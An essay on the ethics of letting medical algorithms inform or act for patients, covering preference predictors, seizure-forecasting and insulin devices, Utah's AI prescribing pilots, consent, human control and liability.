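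Some ethicists propose that doctors in cases like this use an algorithm called a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the version that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would ask many people about their age, education, religion, health and attitudes, and which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would find correlations between these characteristics and the treatments people wanted. Doctors would then enter what they knew about the unconscious patient and receive a probability that she would want a given treatment.

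Critics objected that an estimate based on other people's answers doesn't respect the patient as an individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (P4; Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a language model trained further on material by or about her. The title *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* suggests a dilemma for this proposal. If she once wrote that she never wanted resuscitation, doctors can read that themselves, and if she left only shopping lists, the model has little to learn from. Between these extremes, a model might find a pattern in thousands of messages that nobody has time to read, but an elderly woman living alone may not have left that many.

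### How accurate the predictors are

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) presented the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences. Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build three models that predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, one used information that hospitals are likely to hold, and one also used richer information about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

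*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites research in which human surrogates, even close relatives, were rarely right more than 68% of the time. The models are only slightly more accurate, and accuracy percentages are hard to interpret without the base rate. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time. The unconscious woman might also have nobody to supply the details that the personalised model needs.

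Language models have achieved similar accuracy. According to Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, earlier work found that they could predict average choices with about 70% accuracy, but it was unclear whether they could predict how one patient's choices differ from another's. Doctors would need to know those differences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are more optimistic. They cite a study in which a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes almost as consistently as people repeat their own answers two weeks later. But those attitudes were not about medical treatment, and Earp and colleagues have not yet finished a prototype of their own.

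All these tests used people who could still answer questions, which the unconscious woman can't do. Even if she recovers, illness may have changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are about to lose the capacity to decide, and asking them again if they recover. This would provide better evidence than surveying healthy people, though it would still leave out everyone who never recovers.

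Accuracy could also hide unfairness. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model could learn this pattern and correctly predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation. But the prediction would not show whether she would want it because of her faith or because she feared doctors would give up on her too soon.

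### Evidence about her wishes, or a decision?

In *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, Makins (2024) argues that much of the dispute over preference predictors comes from confusing prediction with decision-making. He examines three prominent objections and concludes that they count only against letting a predictor make the choice by itself, and that they support using it as evidence for the people who decide. Most researchers seem to agree. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related models, found that nearly all studies warned against replacing human decision-makers.

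This distinction still matters when the predictor is the only evidence of the woman's wishes. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives a 70% probability that she would refuse resuscitation. A doctor who followed the more likely answer would let her die. Suppose also that letting her die when she wanted to live would be four times as bad as resuscitating her when she didn't want it. In the threshold formula, H is then 4 and B is 1 for the choice to withhold resuscitation, so the threshold is 80%. At 70%, the doctors should try to save her, even though she probably would have refused.

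The predictor didn't supply the figure of four, and the doctors can't ask the patient for it. They could use another algorithm to estimate how she would have weighed the two mistakes, but they would then have to decide how sure to be of its estimate. At some point people have to choose how to treat a patient whose wishes they don't know, and a hospital can make that choice openly, in a policy it applies to everyone.

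Makins's view also gives the doctors a reason to keep looking for other evidence. A woman with no relatives may have a neighbour, a priest or a family doctor who has heard her talk about dying. The doctors can't reverse a decision to let her die, but they can start a treatment now and stop it later if they find that she would have refused it, so they may have time to learn more.

### Patients as partners

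In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen think patients should do more than state their preferences. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, they describe patients as "fellow workers" who help interpret an algorithm's output. A patient doesn't need medical expertise for this. When she asks why her doctor accepts a recommendation, the doctor has to find reasons, and may notice that he was relying on the software out of habit.

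This is plausible but largely untested. Salloch and Eriksen acknowledge that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by making users more accountable or warning them about it had little success, but they think a conversation with a patient would exert a different kind of pressure. They also argue that their proposal does not put too much responsibility on sick people, since a patient can take part in the reasoning without being liable for the result.

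Asking for reasons works less well when neither person has any evidence apart from the output. Ruth's neurologist can't give her reasons for today's red light. But when they plan in advance how she will respond to warnings, she can tell him what a drowsy afternoon does to her family. She can ask whether anyone has tested the implant on people who sleep as badly as she does. If the manufacturer lets users adjust the alarm, she can help choose the setting. (Letting a device give the drug automatically, with her consent in advance, would be a further step.)

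The woman with the stroke can't take part in a conversation now, but she could have before it. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could fill in a draft of a person's advance instructions while she is still well. She could then correct any wrong answers and approve the rest. If she later lost consciousness, her doctors could use a statement she had checked herself instead of relying on the algorithm's guess.

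## Handing over control: forms, arguments and objections

When a red light comes on, Anna and Ruth each decide whether to take the drug. If an implant released the drug automatically, neither woman would make that decision. A patient can keep decision control (the power to determine what happens), give all of it to a device, or give up only part of it.

### From informing to acting

The forms of control differ in what a person has to do before anything happens.

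| Form | What the algorithm does | Example | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gives a reading or an estimate | The Melbourne implant's lights | Decide how to respond, or ignore it |
| Recommends | Names a course of action | Watson's ranked list of cancer treatments | Accept, change or reject it |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action and goes ahead if nobody objects in time | A wearable defibrillator that sounds an alarm before giving a shock | Press a button to hold off the shock |
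| Acts without asking | Measures the body and treats it | Implanted defibrillators, automated insulin delivery, closed-loop brain stimulation | Change the settings or switch it off, usually at another time |

The philosopher Frederic Gilbert similarly sorts predictive brain implants into those that predict, those that also advise and those that treat automatically. An essay on his work published by the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, points out that predicting and advising are hard to separate, because a warning light already implies that the wearer should do something.

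Ordinary clinical decision support informs or recommends, but autonomous eye screening is harder to classify. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its output is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen her again in a year, and no eye doctor has to look at the photographs. A positive result is only a recommendation, since she can refuse to see the specialist, who will examine her if she goes. After a negative result, probably nobody will look at her eyes again until the next screening, so the software has in effect made the decision for that year.

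An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It can't wait for the patient's approval, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. Adaptive deep brain stimulation, which researchers are testing for Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric conditions, adjusts an electric current when electrodes detect brain activity associated with symptoms. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers involved in this work. One researcher suggested that the device could alert the patient before lowering the current, so that she could override the change.

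A veto helps only if the patient can use it. Suppose Ruth's implant releases the drug two minutes after a red light unless she cancels. If she sleeps through the alarm, she gets a drug she would rather not have at a 32% risk. If Anna's implant instead waits for her approval and she sleeps through the alarm, she misses a drug she wants. The designers have to choose what the implant does when the patient doesn't respond, and the right choice is different for the two women.

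### A closed-loop treatment that works

The best evidence that handing over control can benefit patients comes from type 1 diabetes. People with the disease have to take insulin. Too little damages the body over the years, and too much can make them pass out within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm adjusts the insulin dose from a pump, though most wearers still have to enter their meals.

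Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 112 people to such a system and 56 to a sensor and pump they managed themselves. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and remained at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person with the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by lack of insulin, after the part that delivers insulin from the pump into the body failed.

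Both groups had a sensor and a pump, so most of the difference probably came from letting the algorithm adjust the dose. But insulin is an easier case than seizures, because the algorithm that controls the dose is not the wearer's only evidence. She can prick her finger if she doubts the sensor, and many people can feel when their glucose is low.

### Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an app from the company Nolla Health can issue adults in the state a first prescription for acne, a decision doctors normally make. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's account of the process. The patient proves her identity, gives consent, answers a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, she receives a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. *Utah launches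 AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor.

Physician oversight decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. After that, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involved a side effect or that the app escalated. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

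The physicians give up control here. The patient can still decide not to use the cream, and according to ABC News she can message a physician at any time. She also has some evidence of her own, because she can see whether her skin is getting better.

The safety targets suit a low-risk treatment. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could be as high as about 0.6%. That limit is reassuring for acne creams, whose side effects doctors already know well, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that sometimes kills.

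The target of 95% agreement is less informative, because it allows 25 disagreements in 500 cases and ignores who was right. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela discuss similar figures for Watson for Oncology in *Ethics of medical AI*. In two early studies, Watson's recommendations matched those of local cancer doctors in 76% to 97.9% of cases, depending on the type and stage of cancer. But the researchers counted a match even when Watson had listed the doctors' treatment only as an option to consider.

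Sampling will also miss some mistakes. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes the same mistake in five of them. A 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. A physician will review any mistake that causes a side effect the patient reports, so the mistakes most likely to be missed are those with no noticeable side effects, such as prescribing a cream that does nothing because the rash wasn't acne.

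The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement of the company's technology. An earlier pilot had already caused a dispute. Since January, the company Doctronic has had permission to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, also in stages. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the members wanted an immediate suspension, but the state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good defence of the pilot as it stood in April, but it does not cover the final stage, in which physicians would check only a random sample.

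Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described the renewal pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". According to Sunil, Bressman is not necessarily against AI prescribing but thinks the systems should meet standards comparable to those for doctors. But a doctor's licence covers a very wide range of decisions, and the acne app makes only one kind. It seems fairer to test the app thoroughly on that kind of decision than to require anything like a medical education.

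### The argument for delegation

The general case for letting an algorithm act goes like this:

1. Letting the algorithm act serves the patient's own aims better than any alternative available to her.
2. She has authorised it with adequate understanding, and she can withdraw.
3. Nobody has a right or a duty that requires a human to make the decision.
4. So it is permissible to let the algorithm act.

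The argument applies to one patient and one kind of decision at a time. It might succeed for a woman's insulin pump and fail for software that plans her cancer treatment. It also assumes that delegation doesn't harm anyone else. That is usually a safe assumption for an implant, but not for software that prescribes antibiotics, because overusing antibiotics makes them less effective for everyone.

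### Whether it serves the patient best

Di Nucci and colleagues call delegation strategic when someone hands over a task because the other party will do it better, as with a plumber. Delegation is economic when the aim is to save time or money, as when someone who could clean her own house pays a cleaner. They argue that only strategic reasons could justify letting an algorithm decide on cancer treatment, because the patient wants the best recommendation, not the cheapest.

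These reasons are harder to separate when doctors are scarce. If the nearest dermatologist has no appointments for three months, an app that is worse than the dermatologist may still be the best option a patient has this week. But if there are no appointments because the hospital hired fewer dermatologists once it had the app, the app is the best option only because the hospital removed a better one. The premise that the app is the best available option would still be true for the patient today, but it would not justify the hospital's decision to hire fewer dermatologists.

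Speed can justify delegating to an algorithm that is less accurate than a doctor. Suppose a treatment brings its full benefit if it starts immediately, and loses a tenth of that benefit with each minute of delay. A doctor makes the right choice in 98% of cases but needs five minutes to arrive, while an algorithm makes the right choice in 90% and acts at once. If wrong choices do no extra harm, the algorithm achieves 90% of the possible benefit and the doctor 49%. The doctor would have to arrive within about 49 seconds to match the algorithm.

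This argument is strong for implanted defibrillators but irrelevant to acne. It is weaker for a seizure forecaster than one might expect, because the Melbourne implant's warnings usually left plenty of time to ask the wearer what she wanted. But some warnings came only minutes before a seizure, when she might be asleep, so giving a drug automatically would sometimes help. A stimulator that tries to interrupt a seizure as it begins leaves no time to ask anyone.

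An algorithm with good average results can still fail badly in situations that nobody tested. Some of the researchers in the study by Muñoz and colleagues worried that a device might do something unforeseen once patients left the clinic. One imagined a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder enjoying a family wedding. Her device misclassifies her happiness as hypomania, an abnormally raised mood that stimulation can cause, and reduces the current, so her symptoms return during the celebration. The device would be keeping her brain activity within the intended range, but she had the electrodes implanted to relieve her symptoms.

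Software faults can also affect many people at once. A doctor who misunderstands a guideline harms some of her own patients, while a faulty update could change the treatment of everyone who uses the same device. A trial is unlikely to reveal this risk because it tests the version before the update.

Designers can reduce both dangers by limiting what the device can do. The researchers emphasised keeping stimulation within safe limits and ensuring that clinicians could intervene. A maximum dose limits the harm from any one mistake by an insulin algorithm, though it doesn't make the algorithm more accurate. Giving an algorithm control over a narrow range of actions is therefore easier to justify, even if a wider range would produce slightly better results on average.

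### Consenting once to many actions

An insulin system that adjusts the dose every five minutes can make about 105,000 adjustments a year, all authorized by one decision to wear it. In interviews by Muñoz and colleagues, 74% of researchers raised concerns about informed consent and patients' understanding. One said of adaptive stimulation that "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point".

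The essay published by the IEET starts from Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy. On this account, a person is autonomous if she can set goals and plan how to reach them, has an adequate range of options, and is free from coercion and manipulation. An automatic implant seems to fail this test because it gives her no options when it acts. But she had options when she agreed to the implant, and she can have more when she reviews its settings with her doctors. A seizure would also have taken away her control. She may gain control over the rest of her life by giving up a few decisions.

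The essay compares her consent to a Ulysses contract. In Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. The comparison helps to explain how a person can freely give up a later choice. But it fits poorly with the requirement that the patient be able to withdraw, because Ulysses made sure that he could not.

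One solution is to distinguish between cancelling a single action and ending the arrangement. A patient might agree that nobody will obey her if she demands that the stimulator stop while she is confused by a seizure. She could still have it switched off the next morning. If she could do neither, she would be bound by a decision she might have made years ago, when she knew less about living with the device. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, adds that switching an implant off may be easy, but reversing the surgery is not.

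Philosophers disagree about whether an automatic device reduces autonomy partly because they mean different things by "autonomy". Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues (2021) distinguish two meanings in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, and their distinction also applies to patients. A device that bypasses a person's decisions reduces autonomy in the sense of freedom from interference, but it can increase autonomy in the sense of control over one's own life by suppressing states that take that control away. The second meaning seems closer to what a woman with epilepsy wants. Freedom from interference is still important as a safeguard, because a company or a doctor could easily claim that a device was giving her control over her life when she didn't think so.

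Richter divides autonomy into operational, strategic and moral levels. He argues that people can delegate the two lower levels to a device without threatening their moral autonomy, which no machine has. The argument works well for insulin, where the patient and her doctor choose the target and the device works out how to reach it. It works less well for mood, because the device's seemingly operational adjustment at the wedding enforced somebody's view of how happy the patient should be.

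Consent also has limits when the algorithm keeps learning. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, ask whether a device that changes a user's brain activity in ways that go beyond her original consent could itself violate her rights over her own mind. It could do so only if it were a moral agent and separate from her, and both claims are controversial. It is probably more useful for the patient to ask what she agreed to. If she accepted changes in current strength within a certain range, her consent covers any adjustment inside that range, even one that nobody predicted. An update that makes the device respond to anger as well as tremor needs new consent, whether or not the device is an agent.

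Dependence is another worry. The IEET essay compares an advisory implant to Google Maps, whose users may become worse at finding their own way. A woman who can't forecast her seizures has no such skill to lose, but she may lose habits that would protect her if the device failed, such as telling a friend before she goes swimming. She may also come to depend on the manufacturer, and her right to withdraw from the arrangement doesn't protect her if the company stops supporting the device. In the interviews by Muñoz and colleagues, 39% of the researchers raised the problem of who would provide care and maintain the devices after a trial ended.

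Outside pressure can also weaken the patient's consent. In a hypothetical case from the essay, an insurer covers only people who follow their implant's advice. The device would still only make recommendations, but the patient could lose her insurance if she refused them.

### What six wearers said

In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the fifteen people who had received the Melbourne implant. Four reported feeling more confident or more in control. One of these four said that he could "push on and do what I wanted to do".

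Another of the four described something closer to merging with the device. At first it was "like an alien" to her, but she grew used to it and later said, "it became me". She felt able to bake and shower safely and to make decisions without worrying about what might happen. She also said nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues suggest she may have had a distorted view of what she could do. This would be dangerous with a device that misses some seizures.

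The remaining two did not gain confidence. One ignored the device and "just kept on doing my own thing". The other had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and found that the device was "always beeping and always red". It made her feel that she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed again. A different alarm setting might have helped her, but Gilbert and colleagues also suggest that doctors may be justified in withholding such implants from people who already struggle with their self-image as patients.

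Six volunteers are too few to show how common any of these reactions is, and Gilbert and colleagues say the findings can't be generalised. The interviews also recorded how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. But the interviews do show that the same form of control can have opposite effects. All six had a device that only informed them, yet one handed many of her decisions over to it, one gave it no influence, and one felt it had taken control from her. The trial's average results could therefore hide improvements in some patients and harm to others.

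### Whether a human has to decide

One objection to leaving a medical decision to a machine, even when this helps the patient and she agrees to it, is that she may lose a relationship of trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of a thief who plans a burglary for nine on a Monday, when the owner always leaves the house. The thief relies on her to leave but doesn't trust her to. A man with chronic pain does trust the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. On most philosophical accounts, trust involves expecting goodwill from someone or holding them to an obligation. An algorithm has no goodwill, and nobody can sensibly blame it for letting a patient down. Hatherley concludes that people can rely on AI but can't trust it, and that patients who depend on it for important decisions may lose opportunities for trusting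 relationships.

The distinction seems right, but it doesn't show that a human has to decide. A woman with an insulin pump can trust the doctor who recommended it and the engineers who maintain it, while merely relying on the pump. She may even have a better relationship with her doctor if they no longer spend every appointment discussing doses. The loss is greater when the software replaces the doctor altogether, as it may for some of Utah's acne patients. Someone who wants a cream for a few spots may not mind, but someone with cancer probably would, and she has a good reason to refuse treatment without a doctor.

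The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* that patients have this right. Their reasons include the physician's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable worries about how these systems will affect society. If they are right, a patient may insist on a human but doesn't have to, just as the right to refuse surgery doesn't make surgery wrong. The right therefore supports the condition that she authorise the algorithm, but doesn't refute the rest of the argument.

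The right to refuse the algorithm places a burden on hospitals, because they must employ doctors who have kept up the skills to treat patients without it. If those doctors are less accurate than the algorithm, a patient who refuses it is choosing worse odds, as patients may already do when they refuse an operation.

Patients seem to want a human involved in at least some of these decisions. Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, surveyed 470 people with serious heart disease, mostly in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. They asked who should decide whether a patient receives an implanted defibrillator. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for delegating this decision averaged 2.18 for AI and 3.13 for personalised risk prediction models. The two can be the same technology, so part of the gap may come from the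 word "AI". Respondents strongly wanted to take part in the decision, whatever tools their doctors used.

The question was about whether to implant the device, not when it should give a shock. About 56% of respondents already had such a device implanted, and it can give a shock without anyone's approval. Many people may be happy to let a device act in an emergency but want to discuss with a doctor whether to have it at all. That would be sensible, because there is time to talk before the operation and the choice depends on how the patient feels about shocks and a longer life.

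The respondents volunteered online, often through patient organisations, and were more educated than the general population. They also judged imagined or remembered situations. Lindinger and colleagues think their results support a proposed "right to a human physician". A survey can show that many patients want this, but whether they are entitled to it depends on arguments like those of Hatherley, Ploug and Søren Holm. A patient who had the right could still choose not to use it.

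### Control without approving every action

A human who formally makes the decision may have very little control over it. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) therefore reject the idea that having a "human in the loop" is enough. They adopt an account of meaningful human control with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people and rules around the software, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved to understand what the technology can really do and to be aware of their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

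NarxCare's opioid score fails the tracking condition, although it only advises. Doctors have strong reasons to follow a high score, so their own judgment has little effect on what happens, and the patient's reasons may have even less. In Kathryn's case, it later turned out that her score had counted medication for her pet, which she could have explained in a minute if anyone had asked. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that a system can't respond to reasons that people have no chance to give, and that control over medical AI therefore depends on doctors taking patients' accounts seriously.

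By the same standard, a device that acts without asking can be under meaningful human control. On many insulin systems, a woman can raise the glucose target before she exercises, and the pump then gives less insulin. Its behaviour follows her reasons although she approves none of the individual doses. If her clinic also understands the system and accepts responsibility for it (legal liability is a separate matter), both conditions hold. Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with delegating individual decisions, but it requires adjustable settings and people who can change them for good reasons.

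The account is less helpful when those people disagree. One researcher told Muñoz and colleagues that patients should be able to switch a stimulator off but not adjust it themselves, because those with electrodes in the brain's reward system might misuse it. A patient in pain or distress might want more stimulation than her doctor thinks safe. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to both of them, but doesn't determine who should prevail. It seems a reasonable compromise to let the patient reduce or stop the treatment but require a doctor's agreement to increase it beyond a limit.

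### When delegation might be required

Being morally allowed to hand over control is different from being obliged to, a distinction Di Nucci and colleagues also make. A competent adult may refuse even a treatment that would save her life, so better results alone can't oblige her to accept an automatic device. She may have a duty to other people not to drive when a seizure is likely, but she can fulfil it by not driving instead of accepting the device.

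An obligation on doctors is easier to imagine. Hatherley agrees with Bjerring and Busch that doctors ought to defer to AI that outperforms them at important tasks, but this is an obligation about what to believe. A doctor could accept the algorithm's verdict and still keep the power to act on it. If the decision isn't urgent, the patient may lose nothing when the doctor keeps that power.

A doctor would be obliged to let the device act only if the patient wanted it, its advantage was large and well established for people like her, and waiting for a human would cause serious harm that no milder arrangement, such as a veto, could prevent. An implanted defibrillator meets these conditions for a patient who has chosen it, because she would probably die waiting for her cardiologist to approve a shock. Few other devices come close to meeting them. For most, the strongest duty is probably to tell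 patients that the option exists, and perhaps to provide it, rather than to make them use it.

### Three patients under the same algorithm

Suppose three women have implants with the same forecasting algorithm, and the drug has the same benefits and harms for each of them. Anna's implant only warns her, but she has decided to take the drug after every red light. Clara's implant releases the drug automatically, as she agreed after long discussions with her neurologist. Marta lives hours from any neurologist. A company has offered her the automatic version or nothing, and nobody will check it afterwards.

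Anna and Clara will usually receive the same treatment. Whether Anna has kept more control than Clara depends on how she obeys the device. If she follows a rule she has thought about, and would break it if she had already taken a sedative or knew an electrode was broken, she is still deciding. If she takes the drug without thinking, she has handed over nearly as much control as Clara, and may have thought less about doing so. Ligthart and colleagues likewise note that relying too heavily on a device's information can amount to outsourcing the decision.

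The two arrangements have different practical advantages. Suppose that out of 100 warnings, Anna sleeps through 20 and has a good reason not to take the drug on five others. On the earlier figures, an ordinary dose is worth 0.6 on average, so Clara gains 12 from the doses that Anna sleeps through, but she also gets five doses that she shouldn't have. Automatic release is better for Clara if the total harm from those five is less than 12. A button that let her cancel a dose while awake would give her most of both advantages.

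Marta's case is the hardest. The implant may well serve her better than no treatment, which is her only alternative. She could be right to accept it, and forbidding the company to offer it might leave her worse off. But her consent is weaker than Clara's even if she signs the same form. Nobody has helped her work out whether the drug suits her life, nobody will tell her when the algorithm needs retraining, and she may not be able to have the device switched off. On the account that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio adopt, it is also doubtful that anyone has meaningful control over her treatment, since her reasons can't affect the settings and no clinician is monitoring it.

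The argument for delegation therefore works for Clara but not for Marta, although the device is equally accurate for both. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't solve Marta's problem. She needs someone to explain the implant before she agrees to it, remote checks on the electrodes, and a telephone number she can call to have the device adjusted or turned off. The company could provide all of these without moving a neurologist to her town.

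## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

Suppose Clara's implant releases its drug one afternoon when no seizure is coming. Drowsy from the dose, she falls on the stairs and breaks her hip. A company wrote the software, a hospital monitors the implant, her neurologist prescribed it, and Clara agreed to automatic release. None of them decided that she should have the drug that afternoon.

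### Control and knowledge

*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes two traditional conditions of moral responsibility, which go back to Aristotle. A person must control what she does and understand it and its likely consequences well enough. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless she lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence.

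Habli and colleagues apply the conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis. It uses 48 items from a patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. The doctor makes the final choice, but she can't change how the system reaches its recommendation and often can't understand how it does so. Sometimes she can see that the recommendation is wrong. The record leaves out some of the fluid that patients lose, for example through the skin, so the system may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

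In their view, this puts doctors in a dilemma. A doctor who takes the time to form her own opinion gets little from the system, and one who accepts its advice blindly has even less control and knowledge. The dilemma is overstated for sepsis, because a second independent opinion can be worth having. Clara's neurologist is in a worse position, because he could not have formed his own opinion about that afternoon however long he took, and he wasn't there to stop the dose.

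Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but nobody had enough control and knowledge to be held responsible. The gap in Clara's case is narrower than it looks, because people controlled earlier decisions. Her neurologist chose to prescribe the implant and could have found out how often it gave false alarms, so if he never checked, his ignorance does not excuse him.

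It is also possible that nobody did anything wrong. Even a working implant gives false alarms, and Clara may have knowingly accepted that risk. Her fall would then be like a rare allergic reaction to a properly prescribed antibiotic. It is more troubling if somebody probably did make a mistake, but nobody can find it because so many people worked on an opaque system.

### Blame, explanation and repair

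Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, requiring them to explain what happened, or requiring them to repair the harm. Blame depends on control and knowledge, but a duty to explain or repair doesn't always. A hospital can owe Clara an explanation even if it did everything right. A company can owe compensation for a defective product even if none of its staff were careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product.

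When the algorithm was the only evidence, it seems reasonable to divide these responsibilities as follows.

| Party | Grounds for blame | What they should explain | When they should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Poor testing, or hiding a known fault | How often the algorithm is wrong, and what the device recorded | When the product was defective or the company was careless |
| Hospital | Buying the device without checking the evidence, or failing to monitor it | Who was monitoring it and what they found | When poor monitoring caused the harm |
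| Prescriber | Offering it to an unsuitable patient, or ignoring a known fault | Why it was reasonable to rely on the device | When negligent advice caused the harm |
| Patient | Endangering others, for example by driving under a red light | Her own choices, if they harmed somebody else | When she carelessly harmed somebody else |

Nobody should blame Clara for believing her implant, since she had nothing to check it against. Consenting to a known rate of false alarms doesn't mean she consented to careless testing.

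Developers bear a larger share of the responsibility than people often assume. Graber and Bailey (2016), in *The wizard behind the curtain*, argue that people who design medical algorithms are a kind of healthcare provider. They cite a trial of implanted heart devices in which a longer wait before treating an abnormal rhythm led to fewer inappropriate shocks. Whoever sets the waiting time makes a treatment decision for every patient with the device. A textbook's author doesn't do this, because a doctor has to apply the book to the patient. Graber and Bailey compare the designer to a consultant whose advice a doctor may reject, and think the designer's responsibility is clearest when no doctor is involved.

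Their argument relies partly on the idea that software reproduces its programmer's thinking. That idea fits a hand-written rule better than a trained algorithm like the Melbourne one, whose 16 measures came out of training. But the engineers still chose the training data and the standard an algorithm had to meet before patients saw its warnings, so they can answer for those choices.

In practice, responsibility may fall on the doctor instead. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and may be liable for the delay if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon argues that requiring a clinician's approval shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors,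 who can't reliably catch the errors. The specialist can at least examine the nodule again, but a neurologist who had to approve an implant's warnings would carry the same liability without any other evidence to check them against.

If the implant worked as intended and nobody was careless, Clara probably can't recover any money. A no-fault scheme could pay her without anyone being found at fault. If one wearer in 1,000 were injured each year, at £50,000 per injury, a charge of £50 per wearer per year would cover the claims. Such a scheme would compensate for the harm, but it should not replace the duty to explain, because investigators might otherwise stop looking for faults they could fix.

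### Declining to follow a better algorithm

Under England's Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor who makes the wrong choice is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) uses these tests to argue that a doctor is not automatically negligent if she declines to follow an algorithm that outperforms the average doctor. Negligence depends on what it was reasonable for her to do for this patient, and the algorithm's average performance isn't enough to determine that. She may be better than the average doctor, or the patient may belong to a group for whom the algorithm works badly. If the algorithm is opaque, she may also be unable to estimate how likely it is to be wrong in this case.

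According to Berz, a duty to follow the output can arise only if the device is lawfully in use and suits the patient, an authoritative body has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced that output. In England, the endorsement could come from NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and medical technologies. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the output must justify that decision. Unease is not a sufficient reason, but evidence that the training data left out patients like hers might be.

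But the doctor's judgment about an individual case is uncertain too. She may not know whether she is better than the average doctor, and if she can't say why this patient should be an exception, the average is still the best guide she has.

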